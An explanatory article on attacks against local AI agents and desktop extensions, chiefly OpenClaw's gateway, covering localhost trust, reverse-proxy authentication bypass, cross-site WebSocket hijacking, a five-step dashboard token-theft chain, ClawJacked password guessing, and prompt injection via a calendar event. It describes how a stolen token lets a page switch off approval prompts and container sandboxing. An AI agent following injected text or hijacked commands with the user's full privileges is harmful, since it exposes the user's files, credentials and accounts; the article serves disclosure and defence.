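# Local AI agents and desktop extensions with full system privileges: localhost trust, cross-site attacks and least privilege

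## What local agents and desktop extensions are, and what they can do to a computer

A local AI agent is a program on a person's own computer that carries out actions chosen by an AI model, such as running a command or sending a message. A desktop extension is an installable package that adds tools to a desktop AI application and runs as an ordinary program outside the browser. The agent is called "local" because its actions happen on the person's computer, but the model usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The program sends text to the model and acts on the text it returns.

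Both kinds of software spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced desktop extensions because users struggled with developer tools and with editing configuration files by hand. OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, went from 9,000 to more than 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub in five days, according to *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026). Security researchers took an interest just as quickly, because these programs typically have all the permissions of the user's account and accept text and connections from outside.

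### One request, from the user to the operating system

Suppose a laptop has Claude Desktop (Anthropic's desktop application), a Google Calendar connector, an extension that runs commands, and a web browser. The user types, "Find Thursday's project meeting and make a folder for the notes."

The application sends that sentence to the model, along with the name and description of each available tool. The model replies with a structured request to call the calendar tool for Thursday. The application passes the request to the connector, which fetches the events over the internet, and their text is added to the model's next input. The model then requests a command that creates a folder named after the meeting. The application passes this request to the extension, which passes the command to the operating system. The operating system checks whether the extension's user account has permission to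 create a folder there. It does, so the operating system creates the folder, and the model writes a closing sentence to the user.

The model read text written by the sender of the meeting invitation along with the user's own sentence, and the operating system's check did not take this into account. The application can ask the user to approve the model's request before it reaches the extension, but whether to do so is up to the application. The operating system treats a request for a folder the user wanted the same as one that follows a stranger's instructions in a calendar entry, because both come from the same account.

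### Processes, ports and tool servers

A running program is called a process. Every process runs under a user account, which determines the files it can open and the programs it can start. When one process starts another, the new one (the child process) normally runs under the same account and so has the same permissions.

Processes can also communicate over a network, even when they run on the same machine. A computer connects to itself at the address 127.0.0.1 or ::1, called localhost or loopback. A port is a number that identifies one listening program at an address.

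Claude Desktop and many other AI applications connect to tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server, even if it runs on the same laptop and serves nobody else. The two standard ways to run an MCP server expose the computer quite differently.

In the first, the application starts the server as a child process. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the two exchange messages over the child's standard input and output, one message per line. The server needs no network port for this, so a web page has nothing to connect to.

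In the second, which Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) defines, the server is an independent process that can handle many clients, and each message arrives as a web request to a single address. On a laptop, that address is usually localhost plus a port, and any program on the machine, including the browser, can try to connect to it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) warns that a local server may have direct access to the user's system and that other processes on the machine may be able to reach the server.

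### OpenClaw's gateway and nodes

OpenClaw is built around a local server called the gateway, through which clients send commands to the agent. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* describes the gateway as one long-running process that holds the user's connections to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and other messaging services. By default, it listens on port 18789 of 127.0.0.1. The Mac application, command-line tool and web dashboard connect to it over WebSocket, a type of connection that stays open and carries messages in both directions.

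A client's first message must be a request to connect, and the gateway's authentication settings apply to both local and remote clients. The user must also approve new devices, although the gateway can automatically approve a device that connects directly from the same machine.

Nodes are companion programs that run on the same device as the gateway or on another one, connect to the gateway, and let it use that device's capabilities. A phone might provide its camera, location and screen recording. Luz, who leads research at Oasis Security, also lists system commands and contacts. Someone who controls the gateway on a laptop may therefore also control much of a connected phone.

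Luz also listed the methods available to a client that connects with administrator-level scopes, the widest permissions the gateway grants. Such a client can prompt the agent, read past conversations, schedule jobs and send messages through the user's chat accounts. It can change the gateway's configuration, though the gateway blanks out stored secrets when a client reads it. It can also send commands to nodes, subject to each node's policy, but that limit is weaker than it looks because the client can edit the policies that decide which commands on a node need approval.

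OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, and message anyone on a channel it has access to. In the default setup for a single trusted operator, commands on the host run without an approval prompt, which the documentation calls an intentional user-experience choice.

There is also little inside the agent to contain a mistake. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from input to action through a series of components that, among other things, assemble the prompt, parse the model's reply, pick the tool and check permission. Every component runs with the privileges of the whole agent, so a fault in the parser carries the same privileges as a fault in the component that runs commands. The paper collects 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code. The count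 partly reflects how many people were looking for faults, but it suggests that faults in these components are not rare.

### What a desktop extension contains

Claude Desktop Extensions come as .mcpb (MCP Bundle) files, which ended in .dxt until they were renamed in 2025. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced that the format had moved from Anthropic to the MCP project so that other applications could use it. Each bundle is a zip archive containing an MCP server's code, its libraries, a manifest.json file and sometimes an icon. Claude Desktop unpacks the archive, reads the launch command from the manifest and starts the server as a child process.

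The *MCPB Manifest.json Spec* requires a developer to supply the format version, a name, a version number, a description, an author and the server entry, which includes the command to run. The other fields are optional, including a list of tools, settings for the user to fill in, compatible systems and links to privacy policies.

The application does enforce some of this. A developer at the Japanese company Classmethod notes in *I tried packaging my self-made MCP server as a .mcpb file* that if the manifest sets a minimum version of the Node.js runtime, the extension can't be installed on machines that don't meet it. Claude Desktop also refuses to enable an extension until the user fills in any required settings, such as an API key (a password that one program uses with another), and it stores sensitive values in the operating system's credential store.

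The parts of the manifest that look most like security controls are not enforced. The dialog before installation shows the tools list, but Classmethod found that an extension still works if its developer leaves the list out. The specification also has a flag for servers that generate more tools after they start, so even an honest developer's list may be incomplete.

Folder settings are easier to misread. One example in the specification has a setting titled "Allowed Directories". The user picks some folders, and the application passes the choice to the server as text in a launch argument or an environment variable. The limit depends on the developer's code to refuse paths outside those folders. Without such code, the server can open any file the user can.

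Anthropic's guide for developers, *Claude-plugins-official build-mcpb*, states, "Sandboxing is entirely your job." A sandbox is an enforced limit on what a process can reach. According to the guide, the manifest has no permissions section, so developers cannot use it to restrict file or network access.

In Anthropic's current documentation, a user installing an extension "reviews extension details and permissions" and then grants them. The extension format has no boundary for each permission, though someone used to a phone would expect one, so the user is in effect accepting the whole program. Anthropic's *MCP, plugins, skills, and hooks* describes a version of Claude Desktop in which company administrators can set individual tools on the servers they manage to allow, ask or blocked. Those settings limit which tools the model may call, but not what the server process can reach once it is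 running.

Anthropic's developer documentation now lists desktop extensions in its public directory as deprecated and says the directory accepts no new bundles, but its help page still directs developers to a submission form for them. Users can install a bundle themselves by double-clicking its .mcpb file. Developers who want a local server in the directory now have to put it inside a plugin, a broader package that can also hold instructions and scripts. Putting a server in a plugin does not by itself restrict what the server can do. Red Hat (2026) examined plugins for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and reports that none of their components runs in a sandbox and that each has all of the user's permissions.

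### What "full system privileges" means

Security companies that have studied these extensions tend to describe their access in more alarming terms than Anthropic does, though they are describing the same access. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* refers to full system privileges, and Koi refers to full system permissions. Anthropic's *Desktop extensions* states that an extension can "access only what the user can access".

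A process with full system privileges has all the permissions of the logged-in user's account. It can read, change or delete the user's documents and photos, start other programs, open network connections, and use passwords and keys that the account can read. It can usually set itself to start again at the next login.

These rights fall short of administrator rights, so such a process needs a further password or confirmation to replace protected system files or read another user's private files on the same machine. LayerX lists changing operating system settings among its powers, but it can change only the settings the account is allowed to change. macOS also asks the user before an application reads certain folders or records the screen, though permission given to an AI application generally also covers the extensions it starts.

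The distinction matters little on a personal laptop, since nearly everything worth stealing belongs to one account. Extensions can also reach beyond the laptop. Anthropic's *Deploying enterprise-grade MCP servers with desktop extensions* presents it as an advantage that they use the employee's existing sign-ins and browser sessions and can get to internal wikis and private databases behind the company firewall, but an attacker who controls an extension gets the same access.

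Installing a desktop extension is closer to downloading a program from the internet and running it than to installing a browser extension, although the similar process of a click or two misleads people. A Chrome extension runs inside the browser's sandbox and cannot on its own open arbitrary files or start programs. Developers of both kinds of extension list permissions in a manifest, but the browser enforces those of a Chrome extension. A Chrome extension can still do plenty of damage. One with access to every site, for example, can read the user's webmail. A phone app gets its own storage area, and the phone's operating system controls its access to the camera, the contacts and other apps' data. A desktop extension has neither the browser's protections nor the phone's.

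Desktop programs have always had full system privileges in this sense, and few people worry about a text editor having them. The same privileges are much riskier in a local agent because it chooses its next action after reading material that other people wrote, whereas a text editor opens and deletes files when its user tells it to. Local agents don't technically need these privileges. Microsoft's *Register an MCP server with an MCP bundle* describes an arrangement on Windows in which MCP servers run under a separate user account, but warns that this arrangement does not support bundles.

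### Two routes of attack

The worst outcome for the laptop's owner is remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands of their choice on the laptop. In most software, this takes a bug that makes the program run data as code. Koi reported bugs of this severity in three desktop extensions, and Anthropic confirmed them at 8.9 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale before they were fixed. But an agent with a command-running tool is designed to run commands, so an outsider only has to control which commands it runs. There are two separate ways to try this.

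One is to send commands to the agent's local server, most obviously from a web page, because browsers routinely run code from strangers. Browsers separate sites by origin, which is the combination of a page's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port. Two services on the same laptop with different port numbers therefore have different origins. The same-origin policy mainly restricts reading, and stops a page of one origin from reading another origin's responses without permission from that other origin. A browser will still send some kinds of request across origins, and these can trigger actions even if the page can't read the reply. The policy restricts WebSocket connections even less, and Luz used one to take over OpenClaw's gateway from an ordinary website.

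This kind of attack works because a server accepts a connection it should have rejected, so the server is what needs fixing. The attacker doesn't have to fool the model. The attack also needs something to connect to, so it can't directly reach a desktop extension that communicates with its application only over standard input and output.

The other route is to place text where the model will read it, such as in a web page, a document, an email or the result of a tool call. This text is called a prompt injection if the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. In the case that LayerX demonstrated, the text was in a calendar event, which Claude fetched because the user had asked about the calendar. Closing every port on the laptop would not have helped, because the attacker never connects to it.

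OpenClaw's maintainers make a similar distinction when they sort bug reports. They close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also bypasses a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. That rule is workable for deciding which gateway bugs to fix, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can do. A web page that has gained access to the gateway can send the agent a prompt through the gateway's chat method, and the agent will then act with all the privileges of the user's account.

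## Why localhost traffic was trusted, and where the argument fails

A web page can command a gateway only if the gateway accepts its connection, and many local services relax their checks for anything that connects from the same machine. OpenClaw's gateway listens only on localhost by default, which Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) attributes to an assumption that local access is inherently trusted. The reasoning behind the assumption runs roughly as follows:

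1. Only programs on this computer can connect to a loopback address.
2. Those programs act for the user.
3. So a request that arrives over loopback carries the user's authority.

### The case for trusting localhost

Oasis Security accepts that trusting local connections makes sense for OpenClaw's own clients, which usually run on the same machine as the gateway. Users don't want to approve a tool they have just typed a command into. In Security Boulevard's *Latest OpenClaw Flaw Can Let Malicious Websites Hijack Local AI Agents*, Randolph Barr, chief information security officer at Cequence Security, says local binding and automatic device pairing sped up adoption but weakened the defences.

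Still, a developer can spare users that approval without trusting an address. The gateway can keep a long random token in a file that only the user's account can read. The user's tools can then fetch the token without a prompt, but a web page can't open the file. OpenClaw has moved in this direction. According to its *Network exposure*, setup now generates a token by default, and local clients have to present it.

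The better argument for localhost trust is that a password on the gateway's port would barely slow malware already running under the user's account, which can read the token file and do anything else the user could. OpenClaw makes the same assumption when it admits users of Tailscale, a private-network service, without a token. Its documentation warns that this sign-in method assumes a trusted host and does not protect against hostile processes on it.

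This is correct for malware. But some callers can reach the port without having the user's permissions, so they could not "do the same harm anyway". A script on a web page can't read the user's files or start programs, so a gateway that carries out its requests gives the script powers it didn't have. The same is true of a stranger on the internet whose messages reach the port through another program.

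### Outside visitors with a local address

Only programs on the computer can connect directly to 127.0.0.1, because traffic to that address never crosses a network. However, those programs can pass along what someone outside sends.

As Cruz explains in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, many OpenClaw users installed their assistant on a rented cloud server so they could reach it from anywhere. When they opened the dashboard from home, they got an error telling them to use an encrypted connection or open the page on the gateway's own machine. One common workaround was to run a reverse proxy such as nginx on the same machine as the gateway, to accept connections from the internet and forward them. The visitor connects to nginx, which then opens a second connection to the gateway from 127.0.0.1.

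Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called, treated all these visitors as local clients. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, reported the problem and contributed a fix dated 26 January 2026. O'Reilly and Steinberger warn in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (2026) that outsiders could have skipped authentication and had their devices approved automatically. Until another fix that day, a gateway with no token or password set also gave full access by default to anyone who could reach it, as Fogel and Cohen found in *Caught in the Wild* (2026).

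The proxy fix relies on headers that proxies normally add to record the original visitor's address. If a request has these headers and the proxy isn't on the owner's list of trusted proxies, the gateway no longer treats the connection as local. A tunnel that forwards raw traffic adds no such headers, so the gateway can still treat its visitors as local, although they now need the token.

The same mistake turned up in other parts of OpenClaw. One component receives notifications from BlueBubbles, a bridge to Apple's iMessage. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), this component treated any request from a loopback address as authenticated, so an outsider coming through a proxy could skip the password and inject messages.

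Trusting the proxy itself also created a vulnerability. OpenClaw has a mode in which a proxy signs users in and passes their identities to the gateway in headers. If the proxy runs on the same machine, the owner has to list 127.0.0.1 as a trusted address. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that any other program on the machine could then forge the headers, because it also connects from 127.0.0.1. Since version 2026.5.18, the gateway has rejected these headers from loopback unless the owner opts in.

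### How many gateways were exposed

On 25 January, a researcher identified hundreds of the agent's control interfaces on the public internet, according to the US research nonprofit MITRE (2026). Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 by 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Cruz's team at Bitsight scanned the default port every day from 27 January to 8 February and found more than 30,000 distinct instances in total.

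Later counts were higher. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 in the first 24 hours of its scan. By 12 February the company's count was above 135,000, according to Constantinescu (2026) in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable through known remote-code-execution flaws.

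These numbers don't form a single growth curve, because the scanners used different methods and some added up sightings over several days. They also don't measure how many agents could be hijacked, because an "exposed" instance may just be one that a scanner can recognise. Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* distinguishes services that face the internet from services that let people in without credentials. Censys found that most of the instances it saw still required a token.

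It's unclear how many gateways treated outsiders as local users, but port numbers give the best clue. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) found 47.3% of 17,470 instances on OpenClaw's default port. Another 30.1% were on port 80 and 18.9% on port 443, the standard web ports, which the analysis takes as a sign of reverse proxies. So perhaps half had a proxy in front, and only those with outdated or badly configured software would have treated outsiders as local users. Many of the rest were probably listening on every network address. Some instances did let outsiders in, which Constantinescu (2026), in *Moltbot security alert exposed Clawdbot control panels risk credential leaks*, blames on the combination of localhost trust and proxies. The article also mentions a few that reportedly let anyone run commands on the host.

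In a sample of 2,500 addresses from the same port analysis, 98.6% belonged to cloud or hosting companies, so most of these machines weren't laptops. Attackers were looking for them. When Fogel and Cohen put a decoy gateway online, the first probes arrived within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones bypassed the model and connected directly to the gateway's WebSocket interface.

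### Local programs that act for someone else

On a laptop, the browser is the bigger problem because it runs under the user's account but also runs code from every site the user opens. When a script on one of those sites connects to localhost, the connection comes from 127.0.0.1, just as it would from the command-line tool. Oasis Security thinks OpenClaw's designers probably didn't consider this case.

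Keeping the gateway off the network doesn't help here. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reports that a separate flaw, fixed in version 2026.1.29, also affected gateways that listened only on loopback, because the victim's browser made the connection.

Every account on a machine also shares the same loopback interface. On a shared computer, another person's programs can connect to the user's gateway even if they can't open the user's files. A container, which is an isolated environment for running software, normally has its own loopback address. But if its owner configures it to share the host's network, 127.0.0.1 inside the container is the host's loopback, and a program there could reach the user's gateway without having access to the user's files. The agent's own browser also connects locally, and it may be showing a page that a stranger wrote.

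### Address and origin

A server that trusts localhost infers a connection's origin (the site whose code started it) from its network address, which shows only where the connection starts. Luz describes the result in OpenClaw as a collision between two security models. Under the web's rules, a page from a malicious site is untrusted wherever the browser runs, but at the network layer its connection is indistinguishable from one made by a legitimate local tool.

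The table shows what reaches a gateway on 127.0.0.1 in five situations. The Origin header in a browser's WebSocket request names the page's origin.

| Who is behind the request | Program that connects | Source address | Origin header |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, typing a command | Command-line tool | 127.0.0.1 | Usually none |
| The user, clicking in the dashboard | Browser | 127.0.0.1 | The dashboard's |
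| A stranger whose page is open in a tab | Browser | 127.0.0.1 | The stranger's site |
| A stranger elsewhere on the internet | Reverse proxy | 127.0.0.1 | Whatever the stranger sends |
| Another person with an account on the computer | Any program | 127.0.0.1 | None, or a forged one |

A server can't tell these callers apart by address. The Origin header identifies the hostile page, because the browser sets the header and the page's script can't change it. But a program outside the browser can send any origin, so the server can't use the header to recognise the user's own tools.

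A local service also needs to check a request's origin when the user is signed in, because a page from another site can send requests under that user's login. OSV's *OpenClaw* describes a flaw in the mode where a proxy signs users in. The gateway skipped its origin check on WebSocket connections that arrived with proxy headers, so a page from an untrusted site could connect through the proxy and open a session as the signed-in user, with administrator-level access to the gateway.

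OpenClaw still partly trusts localhost. It continues to approve local devices automatically, and its documentation now calls loopback reachability "a trust boundary in its own right".

### Zoom's local web server

The problem predates AI. In 2019, the video-calling company Zoom installed a small web server on its users' Macs, which listened on localhost and let web pages open the Zoom application. Security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh found that any website could use it to put a visitor into a call with the camera on. He reported the flaw on 26 March 2019, according to Schneier on Security's *Zoom Vulnerability*. Uninstalling Zoom left the server in place, and it would reinstall the application if the user visited certain web pages.

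Zoom defended the server as a way to reduce friction. MacRumors' *Serious Vulnerability in Zoom Video Conference App Could Let Websites Hijack Mac* (2019) reported that the company called it a workaround for changes in Apple's Safari 12 browser and a "legitimate solution". But the server could not distinguish between a request from a meeting link that the user wanted to open and one from a hostile page. Zoom soon released an update that removed the server, and Rapid7 (2019) published the release notes.

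O'Reilly makes the same point about Clawdbot in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, saying that problems such as misplaced trust in proxies have affected ordinary software "for decades". O'Reilly adds that browsers took decades to develop their security model, and that agent developers are still working out their equivalent of the same-origin policy.

### What an agent adds

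A hostile page could make Zoom's server start a call or reinstall an application, but the server had only a few functions to abuse. An agent's gateway gives access to a tool that runs arbitrary commands. In the January case that MITRE describes, the researcher gained root access (full administrator rights) inside an exposed agent's container just by prompting the agent through its chat interface.

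The gateway also gathers credentials that would otherwise be scattered across many applications. Krebs on Security (2026) reports O'Reilly's warning that a misconfigured gateway would expose its complete configuration file to outsiders, including the keys and tokens for every service the agent uses. Fogel and Cohen confirmed in the source code that the gateway returned these secrets in plain text to any client it had accepted. In the version Luz studied a month later, they were blanked out. This helps, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use its connected services without seeing the keys.

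O'Reilly warned that an attacker could read and send messages, and could also filter or rewrite them before the owner saw them, which would make the break-in harder to notice.

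## How a website can command a local agent over WebSocket

When someone opens a stranger's web page, the page's script runs in a browser on the same machine as OpenClaw's gateway. The script can try to connect to the gateway, which takes commands over WebSocket. Browsers put several limits on ordinary web requests between sites but very few on WebSocket connections.

In early 2026, researchers published two attacks on OpenClaw that relied on this. In one, a web page stole the token that protects the gateway, and in the other, a page guessed the gateway's password. The two flaws had different causes, and OpenClaw fixed them almost a month apart, although some reports treat them as one.

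### What a page can do with ordinary requests

*The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) gives the general rule that a page may usually send information to another origin but may not read information from it. A server on localhost may therefore act on a hostile page's request even though the page cannot read the reply.

Browsers do block some cross-origin requests. If a script tries to use a method such as DELETE, or to label its data as JSON, the browser first sends a preliminary request, called a preflight, to check whether the server accepts this from the page's origin. If the server doesn't, the browser never sends the real request. But a request that a plain web form could have produced needs no preflight. Descriptions of the OpenClaw flaws tend to omit this exception and imply that the browser blocks everything the other server hasn't permitted.

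Attacks that exploit the exception are called cross-site request forgery. A page on one site makes the visitor's browser send a request to another server, which carries it out as if the visitor had asked for it. The textbook target is a bank where the visitor is signed in, because the browser may attach the bank's login cookie to the forged request. A local service that trusts localhost is an easier target because the visitor doesn't need to be signed in.

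OpenClaw had a flaw of this kind in the local service that controls the agent's browser. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-26317*, the service didn't check where requests came from, so a malicious page could open tabs, start or stop the browser, and change its cookies and stored data. Since version 2026.2.14, the service has rejected state-changing requests whose headers show that they come from another site.

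A web page that forges ordinary requests can't read the responses, though. It can open a tab but can't see what is in it. It also can't carry on an exchange in which each message depends on the server's last answer, and OpenClaw's gateway requires one. Before a client can connect, it must sign a challenge from the gateway with a cryptographic key, and a page that can't read responses would never see the challenge.

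### What WebSocket changes

A WebSocket connection starts as a web request. The script gives the browser an address, such as port 18789 on 127.0.0.1, and the browser asks the server there to switch to the WebSocket protocol. The browser adds an Origin header identifying the site the script came from, but sends no preflight request. If the server agrees, the connection stays open and the browser passes every message from the server to the script. The script can then read the gateway's challenge and answer it with a key it has just generated.

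The same-origin policy doesn't stop any of this, because the protocol leaves the server to accept or refuse the connection. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) describes a connection between untrusted code and a host that "has opted-in to communications from that code". A server opts in by completing the opening handshake, which requires it to compute a value from the browser's request. An ordinary web server won't do this by accident, so the handshake protects servers that weren't built for WebSocket.

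If a developer forgets to check the Origin header, the WebSocket server completes the handshake for any website. Luz writes that most WebSocket servers don't validate the header, but gives no figures. In early 2026, most browsers also didn't warn the user about these connections, since Chrome's new permission prompt for local connections did not yet cover WebSocket.

Christian Schneider's *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* describes the usual attack. A user is signed in to a web application that identifies users by a cookie. When a hostile page opens a WebSocket connection to the application, the browser sends the cookie with the handshake, and the attacker gets a live connection authenticated as the user.

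OpenClaw's gateway requires a token or password in the client's first message, rather than a cookie. The browser won't supply the token or password for a page, so a hostile page could open a connection to the gateway but could do nothing more without the credential.

Another of OpenClaw's local services, the Browser Relay, lacked even this protection. The Browser Relay is an optional extension that lets the agent use the user's own browser, and its WebSocket endpoint required no token. If the user had installed and enabled the extension, any website could connect over loopback and access sensitive data. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the flaw as *CVE-2026-28458* (2026). OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.1.

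### CVE-2026-25253: the dashboard gave away its token

CVE-2026-25253 is the public identifier for a security flaw involving OpenClaw's web dashboard, which runs in the browser and connects to the gateway. The dashboard keeps the gateway's token in the browser's local storage so that the user doesn't have to enter it every time. Only pages from the dashboard's own origin can read that storage. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) reports that the Mac application supplied the gateway's token and password itself by putting them in the dashboard's web address, and that the dashboard then saved the token from there.

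The dashboard could also take the gateway's address from a link. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) traces in the code how the dashboard saved the new address without asking the user, connected to it immediately, and included the stored token in its first message. Anyone who got a user to open such a link could have the token sent to a server of their choice.

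depthfirst, a security company whose scanning software flagged the problem, says each of these steps is safe in isolation. That seems generous to the first one. Even if the dashboard had kept the token to itself, a user who didn't notice the changed address might have typed their next instructions into a stranger's server.

If the victim's gateway was on the public internet, the attacker could simply log in with the token. Most users ran OpenClaw on localhost, where an outsider has nothing to connect to, so the researcher at depthfirst added a second stage that used the victim's browser:

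1. The victim, who has used the dashboard before, opens the attacker's page.
2. The page opens the victim's own dashboard in another window, through a link that gives the attacker's server as the gateway.
3. The dashboard connects to that server and sends it the token.
4. The attacker's page, still open in the victim's browser, gets the token from the attacker's server.
5. The page opens a WebSocket connection to the real gateway on localhost and signs in.

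The sequence took milliseconds, and the victim didn't have to type or approve anything. The last step worked because the gateway did not check the Origin header at the time.

The attacker's page opens a link, as any page may, and the dashboard carries out the remaining steps. The page therefore never has to read the dashboard's storage, which the same-origin policy would prevent. Branquinho (2026), in *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours*, calls this step a classic case of cross-site request forgery. The attack combines this old weakness of ordinary web requests with the missing check on WebSocket connections.

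Branquinho and colleagues at the security company Ethiack found the flaw independently. They ran an automated AI tester against a live copy of OpenClaw, without the source code, and it had a working attack on the token after about an hour and 40 minutes. The attack also worked on gateways reachable only on localhost, again through the victim's browser. In their version, the page finishes by sending the agent an ordinary chat message asking it to run a command.

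### Turning off the safeguards through the gateway

A chat message might not be enough if the owner has set up protection. OpenClaw can ask the user before running a dangerous command, and can run commands inside a container instead of directly on the computer. An attacker who only controls what the model reads would have to get past both.

In depthfirst's demonstration, the attacker's page used a stolen token to tell the gateway to stop asking for approval and to run commands on the host rather than in the container. It then ran a command of the researcher's choice. The container had no bug and the approval system worked as designed, but the token carried the same permissions the owner uses to change these settings through the gateway's own interface.

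This isn't obviously a mistake by OpenClaw's own standards. Its maintainers regard anyone signed in to the gateway as a trusted operator, and operators need a way to change the settings. Approval prompts and containers are meant to limit the damage when the model does something wrong. They aren't designed to restrain the owner, so they don't restrain someone with the owner's token either.

But it does mean that a user who has turned on several safeguards may in effect have only one, the credential for the gateway. The others would add protection of their own if weakening them required something a web page can't provide, such as a confirmation in a native window on the computer or an edit to a file that the gateway itself can't write. MITRE, which catalogues attacks on AI systems, included both changing the configuration and escaping to the host among the techniques it found in OpenClaw. In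 February 2026, it listed the countermeasures for both as still under investigation.

### What the January fix changed

Ethiack reported the flaw on 26 January 2026, and the fix was in OpenClaw's main code two days later. The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026) dates the release of the fixed version, 2026.1.29, to 30 January.

The dashboard now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. This prevents silent theft of the token, but a user who confirms a malicious address still sends it. OpenClaw's own advisory, republished as OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), gives the root cause as the unchecked address and the automatic connection, and doesn't mention the Origin header. The official description in NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) also covers only the dashboard.

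SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover* compares the patches and finds that the first added only the confirmation, while later versions added a check of the Origin header. Until then, a page that had obtained a token in some other way could presumably still have used it against a gateway on localhost.

The check in the later versions rejects any connection with a missing or invalid Origin header. It accepts other connections only if the origin's host matches the host the request was addressed to, both hosts are loopback addresses, or the owner has put the origin on a list of allowed sites. However, Luz found in February that the gateway didn't apply the check to every client.

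OpenClaw also kept sending credentials to addresses it hadn't verified. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), from the end of March, describes the same error in the command-line tool. During remote setup, the tool accepted discovered gateways without asking the user whether to trust them, and could send them the credentials. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported a feature that could send the gateway's credentials to a loopback address the model chose. This is safer than sending them to an unknown remote server, but any program on the machine can listen on a loopback address.

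### ClawJacked: the gateway let a page guess the password

In the ClawJacked attack, which Luz and colleagues at Oasis Security published on 26 February, a web page connects to the gateway on localhost and tries passwords until one works. It doesn't involve the dashboard or a special link. Three relaxed rules in the gateway made the attack practical.

Each client tells the gateway what it is when it connects. The gateway had a fixed list of client types, including the dashboard, an embedded web chat, the command-line tool and the phone applications. It checked the Origin header only for the dashboard and the web chat. The developers had reasoned that the other clients don't run in a browser, so there was no origin to check.

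The caller sets the client type in its own message, so a script could claim to be the command-line tool. The browser still sent an Origin header naming the hostile site, but the gateway ignored it.

The developers had a point about the other clients. CodeGuru's *WebSockets Meets Security* quotes the WebSocket standard, which says the origin model is no use when the client is a dedicated program. But a web page can't omit the Origin header, so the gateway could have ignored the claimed client type and checked the origin whenever the header was present. The command-line tool, which usually doesn't send one, would have worked as before.

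The gateway also exempted loopback connections from its limit on password guesses. For other connections, it allowed ten attempts in 60 seconds and then locked the client out for five minutes. It didn't count failed attempts from 127.0.0.1 and, according to Oasis Security, didn't log them either.

Finally, the gateway also applied its automatic approval of local devices to the page. A script that had guessed the password could present a device identity it had just made up, and the gateway would silently accept it.

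Luz says none of these weaknesses was enough on its own, so fixing any one of them would have made the attack much harder. A proper origin check would have stopped the page at the handshake, a limit on guesses would have slowed it greatly, and a pairing request would have alerted the user.

Oasis Security ran the complete attack in its lab. The script, running in a browser on an unrelated website, guessed the password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent, while nothing appeared on the user's screen. Closing the tab would end the connection but not necessarily the attack. Luz notes that an attacker could use the gateway to install scheduled jobs.

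### How long the guessing takes

In Luz's tests, a browser script made more than 300 password attempts a second, each with a new connection and a signed answer to the gateway's challenge. At 300 a second, trying a list of 10,000 passwords takes about 33 seconds.

Under the normal limit, an attacker could make ten guesses at once but would then have to wait five minutes for the next ten. Trying the same list would take 1,000 rounds of five minutes, or about three and a half days. The localhost exemption therefore made guessing about 9,000 times faster. The table gives the time needed to try every possibility.

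| What the attacker tries | Number of guesses | At 300 a second | At 10 every five minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common passwords | 100 | 0.3 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Small dictionary | 10,000 | 33 seconds | 3.5 days |
| Large dictionary | 100,000 | 5.6 minutes | 35 days |
| Eight random lower-case letters | 209 billion | 22 years | 200,000 years |
| Token of 128 random bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3.6 × 10²⁸ years | 3.2 × 10³² years |

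Three and a half days may be an overestimate for the small dictionary, because an attacker who stayed just under ten guesses a minute might never trigger the lockout and could finish in less than a day. The victim would still have to keep the malicious page open the whole time. Without a limit on guesses, the attacker needs only half a minute, about as long as people spend on a page before deciding it isn't what they were looking for.

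The lower rows matter more for judging who was at risk. Luz writes that a human-chosen password "does not stand a chance", which is fair for passwords that appear in a dictionary. But guessing eight random letters would have taken years even with no limit on guessing, and no browser could guess fast enough to find a long random token, so users who signed in with a token were safe from ClawJacked. The token's length had not protected them against the earlier CVE-2026-25253, because the dashboard disclosed the token.

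### Severity, and what the February fix changed

Oasis Security says ClawJacked lets any website take full control of a developer's agent. OpenClaw, in its advisory in OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". The attack works only if the gateway is reachable on loopback, which is the default, and uses a password instead of a token. The victim must also open the attacker's page, and the attacker must be able to guess the password in a feasible time.

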